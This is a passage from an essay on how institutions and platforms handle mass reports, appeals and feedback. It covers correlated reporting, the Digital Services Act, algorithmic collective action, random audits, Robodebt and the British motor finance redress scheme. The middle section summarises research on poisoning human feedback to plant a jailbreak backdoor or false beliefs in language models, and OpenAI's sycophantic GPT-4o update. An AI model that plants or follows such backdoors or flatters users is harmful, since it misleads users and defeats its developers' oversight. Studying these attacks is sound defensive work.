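A group of 200 reports with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 counts as about two independent reports. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so recruiting 9,800 more people adds almost nothing. Three strangers who each noticed the same thing independently therefore provide better evidence than all 10,000.

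Using a single correlation ρ for all reporters can make honest reports count for very little. Suppose 190 of 200 reports repeat one organiser's claim, so ρ among them is 1, and the other ten come from unconnected people. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.9, and the formula gives 1.1 effective reports. If the platform first groups the 190 and counts them as one, it gets 11 effective reports. Grouping also protects genuine reports when a guilty target asks friends to send identical reports against him to make the genuine ones look coordinated.

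The formula measures how much evidence there is, not whether it is true, so a group of 190 that counts as one report may still be right.

### Estimating ρ when people hide their links

A platform can estimate ρ for two accounts that have often reported the same items, provided reviewers have since decided those cases. Suppose each account was wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4 per cent of cases. If both were in fact wrong in 12 per cent, then

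ρ = (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

Most accounts don't have enough history for a platform to estimate ρ, the correlation between their errors, directly. The platform then has to look for signs that accounts are linked, such as reports that arrive within minutes of each other, share wording or come from one device, and check how strongly errors were correlated in past groups with the same signs. It can't treat the signs themselves as ρ, because many unconnected people may report a real threat within minutes and agree because they are right.

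Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) shows how well some groups hide such links. It covers influence operations, fraud and other threats but not mass reporting, where the same methods would work. Operators disguised their locations with proxy servers, used separate devices for separate brands, and registered phone numbers that matched their invented identities. One operation used AI to write comments suited to each post, which would defeat a search for repeated wording. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that someone was probably keeping to use once they were older, so an account's age is weak evidence of honesty. Meta says behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts still exposed the networks it removed, but it can't count the ones it missed.

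It is harder for a group to hide its choice of targets. Suppose it controls 1,000 accounts and picks 50 at random for each attack. Any two targets will share 2.5 reporters on average. If the 50 reporters for each target were instead drawn at random from a million active users, the average would be 0.0025. The group can reduce the overlap by using more accounts, but it has to obtain and maintain them. But people from one town or fan club also report the same things, so overlap shows that reporters are connected, not necessarily that they are acting in bad faith.

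### Keeping the decision away from the crowd

Since any estimate of ρ will be uncertain, the safest design uses reports only to decide what staff look at first. At the agency, 200 tips about one pensioner, prompted by a single post in a neighbourhood group, would start one inquiry, and she would keep her supplement until an official had checked the facts. When the reports are right, this delays action. A platform can reduce the harm by briefly limiting how far a dangerous post spreads while it waits for a reviewer, but it should set a short deadline, because a hostile group could get what it wants from a long restriction.

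A brigade can also keep reporting a post until a reviewer removes it, just as an applicant can keep appealing until she gets a lenient reviewer. Once a reviewer has cleared a post, further reports should not reopen the case unless they contain new evidence.

Weighting reporters by their past accuracy improves the queue. If reporters make errors independently, and each is equally accurate on content that breaks the rules and content that doesn't, the best weight for a reporter who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A reporter who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.4, and one who is right 50 per cent of the time gets zero, so one reporter at 90 per cent outweighs five at 60 per cent. A patient attacker can earn a high weight by reporting obvious spam and then use it against a critic, so the platform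 should measure accuracy separately for each kind of rule.

Weighting reports by the sender's past accuracy also favours organisations over individuals. Google created a separate channel for trusted copyright owners who send many notices, and said that smaller senders made proportionately more errors. The EU's Digital Services Act gives priority to reports from approved "trusted flaggers". One of them, the Lithuanian group Debunk.org, says its reports led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025, along with an estimated 5.9 million scam advertisements, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). A photographer who finds one stolen picture has no record of accurate reports, so the platform should reserve some reviews for first-time reporters.

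Another approach gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. X uses it for Community Notes, which users write to add context to misleading posts. Its model predicts how user *u* will rate note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale the model learns from past disagreements. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support. The note's own score, *i*ₙ, rises only when people on both sides rate it highly, and X displays notes whose score is high enough.

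If this method were applied to reports, 40 from each side of a political dispute would count for more than 300 from one side and two from the other. An attacker would need convincing accounts on both sides. The method fails people whom both sides dislike, and it can overlook abuse that only its victims recognise, such as a slur in a minority language. It would also be useless for the agency's tip line, because neighbours have no rating history.

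Telling the target before acting is simpler and works almost anywhere. The T-shirt sellers could have shown Google that neither Amazon nor Elon Musk had complained about them. The agency could write to the pensioner with the gist of the allegation and give her 14 days to answer. A fraudster could use those 14 days to move money, so the agency needs an exception for when it has specific evidence of that risk. It should not treat silence as an admission, since an ill or frightened person may not reply.

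### Suspending people who abuse the channel

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act addresses frequent and manifestly unfounded notices and complaints. A platform must judge each case on its facts, including the number of unfounded submissions, their share of everything the person sent, the seriousness of the abuse and its consequences, and, where possible, the person's intention. Its terms and conditions must explain the policy, give examples, and state how long a suspension lasts. Small companies are generally exempt.

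Judging people by the share of their notices that are manifestly unfounded, rather than the number, protects those who report a great deal. A rights group that sends 10,000 notices, 100 of them manifestly unfounded, appears by this test to be right most of the time, while someone who sends 40, 38 of them manifestly unfounded, is probably abusing the system. A notice is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see without any real analysis that it is baseless, so a mistaken but arguable complaint doesn't count.

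Article 23 would have suited the case of the two men in Google's lawsuit, who averaged 1,800 web addresses per account. It does much less against 200 people who each send one false report, because none of them has done so frequently. If the platform can show that one person controls all 200 accounts, it can add up their reports. Meta's *Security* says the company removes each hostile network as a whole instead of account by account, but it does so under its own rules. Article 23 covers notices about illegal content and complaints about the platform's decisions. Its wording doesn't clearly cover reports that a post only breaks the platform's own rules, which is what many brigades would allege.

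The platform should keep an emergency route open even to people it has suspended, because someone who filed 30 baseless reports against a rival may receive a genuine death threat the following week.

### Telling a genuine campaign from brigading

People with a real grievance also organise. Suppose the agency's system misreads the payslips of people paid fortnightly, and a union gives 300 of its members a template letter. The letters arrive in the same week, share most of their wording and come partly from the union's computers. They look coordinated because they are, but every one of them may be right. Real names don't distinguish the union from a brigade, since the Vietnamese network relied largely on real people's accounts.

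Meta defines mass reporting and brigading by their purpose. Gleicher defines mass reporting as working together to get an account or content "incorrectly taken down". Meta uses "brigading" more narrowly than usual, for mass comments, posts and similar behaviour meant to harass or silence people. In 2021 it removed a network in Italy and France that brigaded doctors, journalists and officials, but it did not ban all content from the anti-vaccination movement behind the network. The word "incorrectly" makes the definition of mass reporting hard to apply, because the platform can't know whether a removal would be incorrect until it has examined the complaint.

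Reviewers should first ask whether the complaint would justify what the group is asking for if one unknown person had sent it with the same evidence. When everyone makes the same claim about one target, reviewers need to check it only once. Neither the number of signatures nor the organisers' use of a template affects whether the claim is true.

When each person complains about her own case, the agency can check a random sample. Suppose it examines ten of the union's 300 letters in full and accepts the campaign as genuine if at least three are well founded. It will wrongly reject the campaign about 5 per cent of the time if half the letters are sound, and wrongly accept it about 1 per cent of the time if only one in twenty is. If the agency accepts the campaign, it has reason to look for a common fault and correct it for everyone. If it rejects the campaign, it must not dismiss the other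 290 letters, because some of those members may have been wrongly refused for reasons specific to their cases.

People can make true complaints for hostile reasons. Neighbours may report a pensioner's undeclared lodger because they want someone of her ethnic origin out of the building. If the lodger pays rent that affects her entitlement, the agency can't ignore it. It should ask whether it would normally pursue a claimant for the same thing after a single tip, and treat her no more harshly because forty people wrote. A platform that receives thousands of accurate reports about a dissident's angry replies could ask the same question. If one such reply usually earns a warning, he should get one, and the reviewer should also look at the accounts that provoked him.

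## Letting a system learn from challenges without letting groups steer it

If the agency trains its model on appeal results, a campaign that wins its appeals can keep affecting decisions long after the reviews end. Each successful appeal produces a record that pairs the applicant's facts with the corrected outcome, and a model retrained on these records becomes more likely to accept similar applicants, including people who have never appealed. At the example agency, 1,000 wrongly refused people a year don't appeal, and learning from the 500 who appeal and win may be the cheapest way to avoid repeating the same errors. But if a false appeal fools a reviewer, retraining on it can also change decisions about other applicants.

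### From a rating to an updated model

Chatbot developers learn from users in several steps, which *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model until it writes answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It allows a few thousand human choices to determine the scores of many more unrated answers. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

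Feedback can also take effect without retraining. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, examined systems that write computer code and listed seven kinds of component that can use feedback from users, including filters that block insecure code and stores of earlier answers that the system reuses. They built two such systems and fed them malicious feedback. One looked up users' past corrections and used them as examples, while the other kept retraining on them. Both then suggested harmful code, and the existing defences the researchers examined were ineffective. The researchers attacked only systems they had built themselves, so the results don't show that anyone has done this to a commercial product.

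### What a few hundred ratings can do

Rando and Tramèr studied a dishonest annotator who rates answers for the developer and wants to plant a secret word that makes the finished model obey harmful requests. Mislabelling 0.5 per cent of the preference data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75 to 44 per cent when the word was present. But the annotator had to mislabel about 5 per cent of the data to affect the language models they tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Less was enough if the annotator targeted only one harmful topic. Even with 10 per cent of the data mislabelled, the reward models remained just as accurate on ordinary conversations, so a routine test would not have exposed the problem.

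*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary user might be able to steer a model with much less work than supplying five per cent of a large dataset. The simulated user could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not write the answers. The researchers trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 200 from this user and the rest from a public dataset. The user wanted the model to treat an invented animal, the "wag", as real. Before training, the model picked the false statement in 5 per cent of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 or 65 per cent, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

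With false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. It was still 73 per cent when the researchers mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, so the number of hostile ratings seemed to matter more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract this.

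The effect was weaker when the model had to write its own answers. It mostly reverted to what it had learned earlier, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16 per cent of answers contained false content. Insecure code was the exception, with the security flaw appearing in 60 per cent of the model's solutions to open coding tasks after 200 hostile ratings. This may be because the model could already write such code, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. With another common training method, the figures for the invented animal were much lower, at about 11 per cent for two-option questions and 5 per cent for open ones. Commercial developers may also filter ratings in ways that the researchers couldn't test.

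The two studies used different training methods, which may explain part of the gap between 5 per cent and 1 per cent. The attackers' aims also differed. Rando and Tramèr's annotator wanted a word that would work with any harmful request, while Hillel and colleagues' user wanted to change what the model said about a single subject. A broker who games a benefits agency also has a narrow aim, because he cares only about decisions on people like his clients.

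### A failure without an attacker

Ratings can make a model worse even when every user rates sincerely. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

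The standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and went ahead because the users had reacted well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The next day the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

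A benefits agency's feedback is even more one-sided. People appeal against refusals, but hardly anyone appeals against a payment they shouldn't be getting. If the agency adds only reversed refusals to its training data, every new record is labelled "accept", and the model will gradually come to accept too many claims. The agency should therefore also add the 1,500 appeals that failed, labelled "refuse". These still wouldn't reveal wrongful acceptances, so the agency also needs to check a random sample of awards.

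### How 17 per cent becomes 83 per cent

Suppose the agency retrains its model after a year in which reviewers reversed 600 refusals. Of these reversals, 500 corrected genuine errors, and a broker won the other 100 with false letters from employers. The false reversals are only 17 per cent of the total, but they could still do a lot of damage because the broker's clients all belong to one narrow group, applicants for the wage top-up who have no payslips and send an employer's letter instead. This group had only 20 genuine reversals, so 100 of its 120 reversals, or 83 per cent, were false.

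A model trained on past cases judges an applicant largely by the cases that resemble hers. Suppose 80 other people in this group appealed and 20 won. Without the broker's clients, the group's success rate would be 25 per cent, the same as the agency's. With them, it is 120 in 180, or 67 per cent. If the model accepts an applicant whenever most similar past cases ended in acceptance, it will switch from refusing the whole group to accepting it. The agency's overall success rate rises only from 25 to 29 per cent, which a manager could easily put down to chance.

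The 80 people who appealed without the broker were among 400 whom the agency refused. If one in eight of the 320 who did not appeal was entitled to the top-up, as in the agency overall, that adds 40 people and brings the total entitled to 60 of the 400. If 400 similar people apply the next year, the retrained model accepts them all, which avoids 60 wrongful refusals but makes 340 wrongful awards. The broker's next clients also get the top-up without appealing, so no reviewer reads their letters.

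The agency can't solve this by ignoring reversals in small groups. A model is likely to make mistakes about groups that are rare in its records, and people in those groups may have few other ways to correct it. If the 100 extra reversals had been genuine, the same retraining would have ended a serious injustice.

### When a group has good reasons to steer a model

Some researchers think workers and consumers should be able to use this kind of influence. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes earlier work on "data leverage", in which people change the data they give a platform to make a profitable technology less effective. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) instead considers a group that tries to redirect the model towards a result its members want.

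Researchers tested whether a group could steer a language model that tagged CVs with up to ten computing skills, using almost 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers. Members of the simulated group added an inconspicuous mark to their CVs and changed the skill labels. The model then learned to give the group's chosen skill to almost any CV with the mark. Fewer than 100 altered CVs were enough, or a few hundred if members could change the text but not the labels.

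The mathematics explains why so few people can succeed. Let α be the share of people who belong to the collective, ξ (xi) the share of unaltered records that already carry the mark, and *S* the success rate the collective wants. If the company's model makes the best possible predictions from its data, then even in the least favourable case the collective will succeed once

α = ξ/(1 − *S* + ξ)

A 90 per cent success rate requires about 1 per cent of people to take part when the mark appears in one record in 1,000, but only 0.1 per cent when it appears in one in 10,000. The broker benefits from the same effect because few other records in his clients' group compete with theirs.

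Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because people are entitled to pursue their own interests when these differ from the company's. Freelancers may have no other influence over how a platform ranks them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a gentler example of music listeners coordinating their playlists so that a platform recommends underrepresented artists more often. The strategy largely preserved other users' recommendations. The work leaves others to build an app for organising listeners.

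The playlist example is easier to defend than the CV experiment. No single recommendation is correct, and listeners who add a song to their playlists give the platform real information to learn from. In the CV experiment, the method succeeded when the model attributed the skill to anyone whose CV had the mark, whether or not she had the skill. It would help someone who can't program as much as an underrated programmer, and an employer couldn't tell them apart.

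Union members can appeal a benefits agency's decisions with accurate payslips, so the union doesn't need to plant a mark. If the reversals are right, they should change the model, however closely the members worked together. The difficulty is that the agency may be learning from the union and the broker in the same year. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) have begun to study how several groups of different sizes and aims influence one classifier, a question most earlier work ignored.

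### Checking and limiting what the system learns

The simplest defence is to decide each case immediately but wait before training on it. The applicant gets her money, and the agency holds the record back from training for, say, six months. By then, tax records and later payslips may show whether she really worked the hours in the employer's letter. The agency should also keep the record out of any store of past cases that the system consults until the six months are up.

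Delaying a model's learning from reversed decisions harms other people if the reversals were correct. If a fault causes 50 wrongful refusals a month, a six-month delay allows 300 more. When reviewers can identify the fault, staff should correct it directly instead of waiting for the model to learn the correction from examples.

Before it releases the records for training, the agency should have a second reviewer recheck a few randomly chosen reversals from each group of similar cases. Rechecking five from each of 20 groups would use 100 of the agency's 1,000 spare reviews and, at €200 per review, cost €20,000. In the broker's group, about four of the five reversals would be false. The second reviewer would need to contact employers or check rosters, because a reviewer who relied on the same letters would probably be fooled too.

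#### Limits on each person's influence

Capping each person's contribution wouldn't stop the broker, whose 100 clients each won one appeal. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) makes the more general point that an algorithm that withstands any single dishonest person may still be manipulated by a group. Members can also pool their data to estimate which strategy will work best and how likely it is to succeed.

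Differential privacy is a strict form of individual cap. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which training limits how far any one record can move the model at each step, then adds random noise. A number, ε (epsilon), describes the protection. Apart from a small allowance for failure, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε. When ε is 1, that limit is about 2.7 for one record, but for 100 coordinated records it is *e*^100, which is too large to be a useful limit.

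Solanki and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits, photographs, CVs and bank customers' records. With stronger privacy, a collective needed more members to influence the model, but the model was also less accurate. They conclude that a company can't use privacy to rule out significant influence by groups without making its model uncompetitive. The noise added to protect privacy also hinders groups with a fair complaint, and earlier research they cite found that training with it can reduce accuracy for minorities. They warn that platforms could use privacy as a pretext for resisting collective action, though they found no specific evidence that any had.

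#### Limits on each group of cases

If the agency can use the methods for detecting coordinated reports to show that one broker prepared the 100 false appeals, it can count them as a single record. The success rate in that group then falls from 67 to 26 per cent, and the model keeps refusing.

When the links are hidden, the agency can instead limit how much one retraining changes any group's recorded success rate. With a limit of ten percentage points, the rate in the broker's group would rise from 25 to 35 per cent, too little to change the decisions. The limit would also delay a justified correction. If the 100 reversals were genuine and the pattern continued, the recorded rate would not pass 50 per cent until the third retraining. Whenever a group reaches the limit, staff should examine its cases and lift the limit if the reversals are sound.

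The agency should also run the old and new models on last year's applications and list the groups whose results differ most. In the example, the overall acceptance rate rises only from 90 to 90.4 per cent, but all 400 extra acceptances come from one group. This comparison could catch a harmful change that no one had thought to test for, such as the flattery at OpenAI. Keeping the old model ready lets the agency switch back quickly, though it may struggle to recover money it has already paid out.

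### Removing the reward for dishonest ratings

Another approach is to combine people's ratings with a strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing RLHF methods designed for people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

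In one of their examples, restated here with everyday qualities in place of abstract ones, two people rate a chatbot's answers. Anna cares only about detail and Ben only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on brevity. If both people are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75 in total. But if Anna pretends to dislike brevity as much as Ben likes it, their opinions on brevity cancel out, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Anna gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. In the worst case, one such rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

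Preventing all manipulation can greatly reduce the raters' total satisfaction. With *k* raters, a strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the total satisfaction that the best choice would give. The proof uses a result from voting theory that a method nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one of ten raters, the other nine may get nothing they want.

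Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality and uses the median. If three people give brevity weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.5, the median is 0.4. If the third exaggerates and reports 5, the median is still 0.4, but the average rises from 0.3 to 1.8. Because the estimates contain errors, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as she rates more answers.

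With *d* qualities, *k* raters and *n* ratings from each, the loss compared with the best choice is at most roughly proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to provide four times as many ratings to keep the second term constant. The proof also assumes that each rater's opinion is a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the system can vary each quality independently of the others. The second assumption often fails for real answers, because adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

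The guarantee covers one rater who lies while everyone else's ratings stay the same. If 100 of 120 ratings come from one group, that group can set the median wherever it likes, so this method would not have stopped the broker. The method also treats each rating as a preference to satisfy, which suits choosing a chatbot's tone much better than deciding whether an applicant worked sixteen hours a week, because the agency needs the employer's roster to decide that.

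## Moving from individual appeals to checks on the whole system

The measures described so far keep individual appeals and try to protect the people who review them. Some critics doubt that any such protection can work for long and would rather put the effort into systemic challenges, such as audits and group claims, which test how a system decides across many cases.

### The argument that generous appeals cannot last

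Chatbots let people write challenges with almost no effort, but officials still need as much time to review each one. People can get around per-person limits by using brokers or inventing identities, and they can use each answer to make their next challenge more convincing. If all of this is right, challenges will keep becoming more numerous and plausible while reviewers' capacity stays the same. The institution will eventually have to charge for challenges, leave most of them unread or let another machine answer them, and the generous right to challenge decisions will formally remain but not work in practice.

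Part of this argument predates chatbots. Keller (2022), in *The DSA’s Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, noted that courts can consider each case carefully because fees, formalities and early dismissals keep most disputes from reaching a full hearing. The EU's Digital Services Act, then still a draft, would by contrast require platforms to give a full process to anyone who clicked a few buttons. Keller added that spammers and trolls already filed enormous numbers of groundless appeals.

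Chatbots have made appeals easier to write but not easier to prove, because they can't change the income shown in the tax office's records. If the agency decides appeals on evidence from tax offices, employers and banks, a groundless appeal will usually fail however well it is written, although somebody still has to look at it.

Extra identities matter less to a benefits agency than to a platform. Even if everyone refused by the example agency appealed, reviewing every refusal would be expensive but not absurd. Reading all 10,000 appeals at €200 each would cost €2 million, or €3 million if machine-written appeals took 50% longer to read. If every refusal concerned the rent supplement of €1,800 a year, the 1,500 wrongly refused applicants would lose €2.7 million in the first year.

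Keller wrote that YouTube would have to carry out the draft law's process about four billion times a year for comments alone. If AI agents appealed every time and each review took one minute, YouTube would need more than 40,000 full-time reviewers. By comparison, Facebook employed about 30,000 people for all its moderation. The final law no longer requires platforms to explain the removal of deceptive bulk advertising, which probably accounts for many of those comments.

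Review capacity can also grow. In 2018 a federal judge ordered the American government to clear 426,594 appeals waiting for a hearing under Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people. The backlog had fallen to 60,062 by the end of September 2021, according to the AHA, the hospital association that had sued, and to 52,641 three months later, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *HHS Reduced Medicare Appeals Backlog by 88% During FY 2022 Q1*.

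The decision-maker's conduct also affects the number of appeals. *Medicare Appeals Process*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says that new cases at the hearing stage fell from 432,534 in fiscal year 2014 to 235,543 the next year. The health department attributed the drop partly to a pause in the work of contractors who searched old claims for overpayments.

What people learn from earlier answers does harm only if they can exploit it. An applicant who learns that the agency wants bank records of her rent payments knows how to prove her case, whereas knowing which story moves a lenient reviewer could let her win without one. The argument that answers help people game the system is therefore strongest against a service with free accounts, vague standards and no outside records. It is weakest when the service knows who its applicants are and can verify what they say.

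### Accuracy as a management problem

Individual appeals can leave many errors uncorrected even without flooding. In the agency's ordinary year, reviewers decide all 2,000 appeals correctly, and 1,000 wrongful refusals still stand. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that the constitutional guarantee of due process, or fair procedure, entitled people to a hearing before a state cut off their welfare payments. Four years later the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wrote about the "management side" of due process. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, his point was that fair hearings can't ensure accurate decisions, so agencies also need a system of quality assurance.

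*Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) describes a system in which an agency sets standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, continuously measures its decisions against them, and changes its working methods in response. The report was written for ACUS, the body that advises American agencies on procedure. Many American agencies have adopted quality assurance programmes of this kind, but there is very little evidence on how well they work.

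Automation strengthens the case for quality control. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, observed that programmers inevitably alter a rule when they turn it into code. A hearing about one applicant may never reveal the change, but a tester could run thousands of invented cases through the program and compare the results with the law. Citron argued that having officials actively look for errors could replace part of what hearings used to do.

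In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) applies similar reasoning to online platforms and argues that lawmakers should concentrate on the choices a platform makes before any particular case arises. Lawmakers tend to demand more rights of appeal instead, because they picture moderation as a court that judges one post at a time. The earlier choices include the confidence threshold at which a filter deletes a post and the number of moderators hired for each language. If a platform hires too few people who read Burmese, they will misjudge thousands of Burmese posts, and restoring the handful that users appeal does not fix the shortage.

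Keller also noted that appeals tend to come from more privileged people, such as men. Users might get fairer results if platforms reviewed random samples of removed posts instead, or gave expert groups enough information to challenge removals.

Some ombudsmen can investigate a problem without waiting for a complaint. The public services ombudsman for Wales gained this power in 2019 and has used it to examine homelessness and the needs of carers. But in October 2025 the office told a Welsh parliament committee that it was at capacity after a record 3,500 complaints in a year, and that people were using AI to write their submissions, Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*. It also warned that budget cuts could jeopardise its wider investigations. When resources are short, complaints have an advantage over these investigations because someone is waiting for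 an answer to each one.

### Auditing a random sample of refusals

An audit can measure the errors that appeals leave out. The agency draws refusals at random, whether or not the applicants appealed, and reviewers decide each one afresh. If *p* is the expected share of wrongful refusals and *e* is the margin of error the agency will accept, the number of cases it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

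The value 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, so about 95 in 100 such audits would produce an estimate within the margin of the true rate. For a rate of 15 per cent and a margin of three percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.1275/0.0009, or about 544 cases, even for an agency with ten million refusals.

The audit would cost about €109,000 and fit within the 1,000 reviews the agency can spare in an ordinary year. If the reviewers found 82 wrongful refusals, the agency could estimate that between 1,200 and 1,800 of its 10,000 refusals were wrong. The agency could audit awards in a similar way to look for successful gaming. If about 2 per cent of awards are unjustified, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 reviews, so the agency might alternate between the two audits from year to year.

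Nobody can flood the sample or choose what goes into it, so a broker who files 5,000 appeals doesn't add any cases. The agency can cheat, however, if it knows which cases the auditors will see. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. If the agency learned which 544 files were in the sample and corrected half of the errors beforehand, the auditors would find 41 errors and report an error rate of 7.5 per cent. Someone outside the agency should therefore draw the sample after the decisions are final, and copy the files immediately.

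The margin of three points doesn't allow for the reviewers' own mistakes. If they marked 5 per cent of the sound refusals as bad and missed 10 per cent of the bad ones, they would on average report a rate of almost 18 per cent. Having two reviewers check some of the files independently would show how often they disagree.

An audit can also show why refusals go wrong. Suppose 49 of the 82 errors come from misreading fortnightly payslips. About 900 of the 10,000 refusals probably have the same cause, and the agency can rerun them all. If reviewers had spent the same time on 544 ordinary appeals, they would have corrected about 136 errors.

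### Robodebt

Finding a common fault does little good if the institution keeps repeating it. Between 2015 and 2019, Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme, wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money for overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and properly claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to have hidden the income from the months on benefits. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected debts calculated this way. The government accepted each decision but kept using the method on everyone else.

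A group claim with 648,000 members (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’*, 2021) produced a wider remedy. In a settlement the Federal Court approved in June 2021, the government agreed to pay A$112 million and stop pursuing invalid debts from certain members (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The broadcaster SBS reports that a public inquiry later uncovered information this settlement had not taken into account. The claimants' lawyers appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

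The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required group members to register by 6 March 2026 to claim any of the new money, though the court later accepted some late registrations. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people will share the compensation. That works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Some people in the original group may not have been eligible, but a registration deadline excludes people who miss or distrust official letters, much as an appeal does. By contrast, the government could use its own records to refund or cancel the unlawful debts.

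Those who registered can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but don't expect to start paying on individual assessments until mid-2028.

### The British motor finance scheme

A regulator can order a remedy for everyone affected without a group claim. British consumers took out more than 30 million motor finance agreements between 2007 and 2024, according to *FCA Confirms Motor Finance Redress Scheme* (Stevenson, 2026). In most cases, the lender paid a commission to a broker, usually the car dealer, and some arrangements let the dealer earn more by charging the customer a higher interest rate. Tens of thousands of complaints reached the Financial Ombudsman Service. In January 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) paused the handling of complaints, and in March 2026 it published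 rules for a compensation scheme to replace them.

Lenders must search their own records and contact the customers they owe, including those who haven't complained, as Mondaq's *Motor Finance Redress* explains. They calculate compensation with a formula from the FCA. For loans made since April 2014, it assumes that a fair interest rate was 17 per cent lower than the rate charged, so a loan at 10 per cent should have cost 8.3 per cent. City AM's *FCA slashes banks’ motor finance payouts as redress scheme finalised* reports that the scheme covers 12.1 million agreements and should pay £7.5 billion, in payments averaging £830. Those figures imply about nine million payments, or three for every four eligible agreements. The other costs come to about £1.6 billion, or less than £180 per payment. By comparison, a lender pays the ombudsman £680 for a single complaint, on top of the cost of its own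 staff's time.

At the end of November 2026, however, lenders still did not have to pay anything under the scheme. Three lenders and the consumer organisation Consumer Voice had challenged it in court. The Upper Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July and will hear the challenges between 16 February and 3 March 2027, according to Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026). Meanwhile, lenders have to tell most complainants who are owed nothing that this is the case. If the tribunal overturns the scheme, lenders may have to answer complaints individually within eight weeks, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*. The FCA acknowledges in *Legal challenges to motor finance compensation scheme* that some consumers would not complain in that case.

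On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the compensation. LBC's *Motor finance redress set for more delays as FCA admits calculation errors* reports an average effect of less than £10 per agreement, but that could still come to almost £90 million across nine million payments. Consumer Voice fears that some people have received letters wrongly telling them that they don't qualify. Auto Express' *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* reports the group as saying that the errors came to light only while the FCA was preparing to defend the scheme in court. A mistake in a remedy for millions of people can affect all of them, so someone has to be able to challenge the remedy too.

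### Deciding many Medicare appeals from a sample

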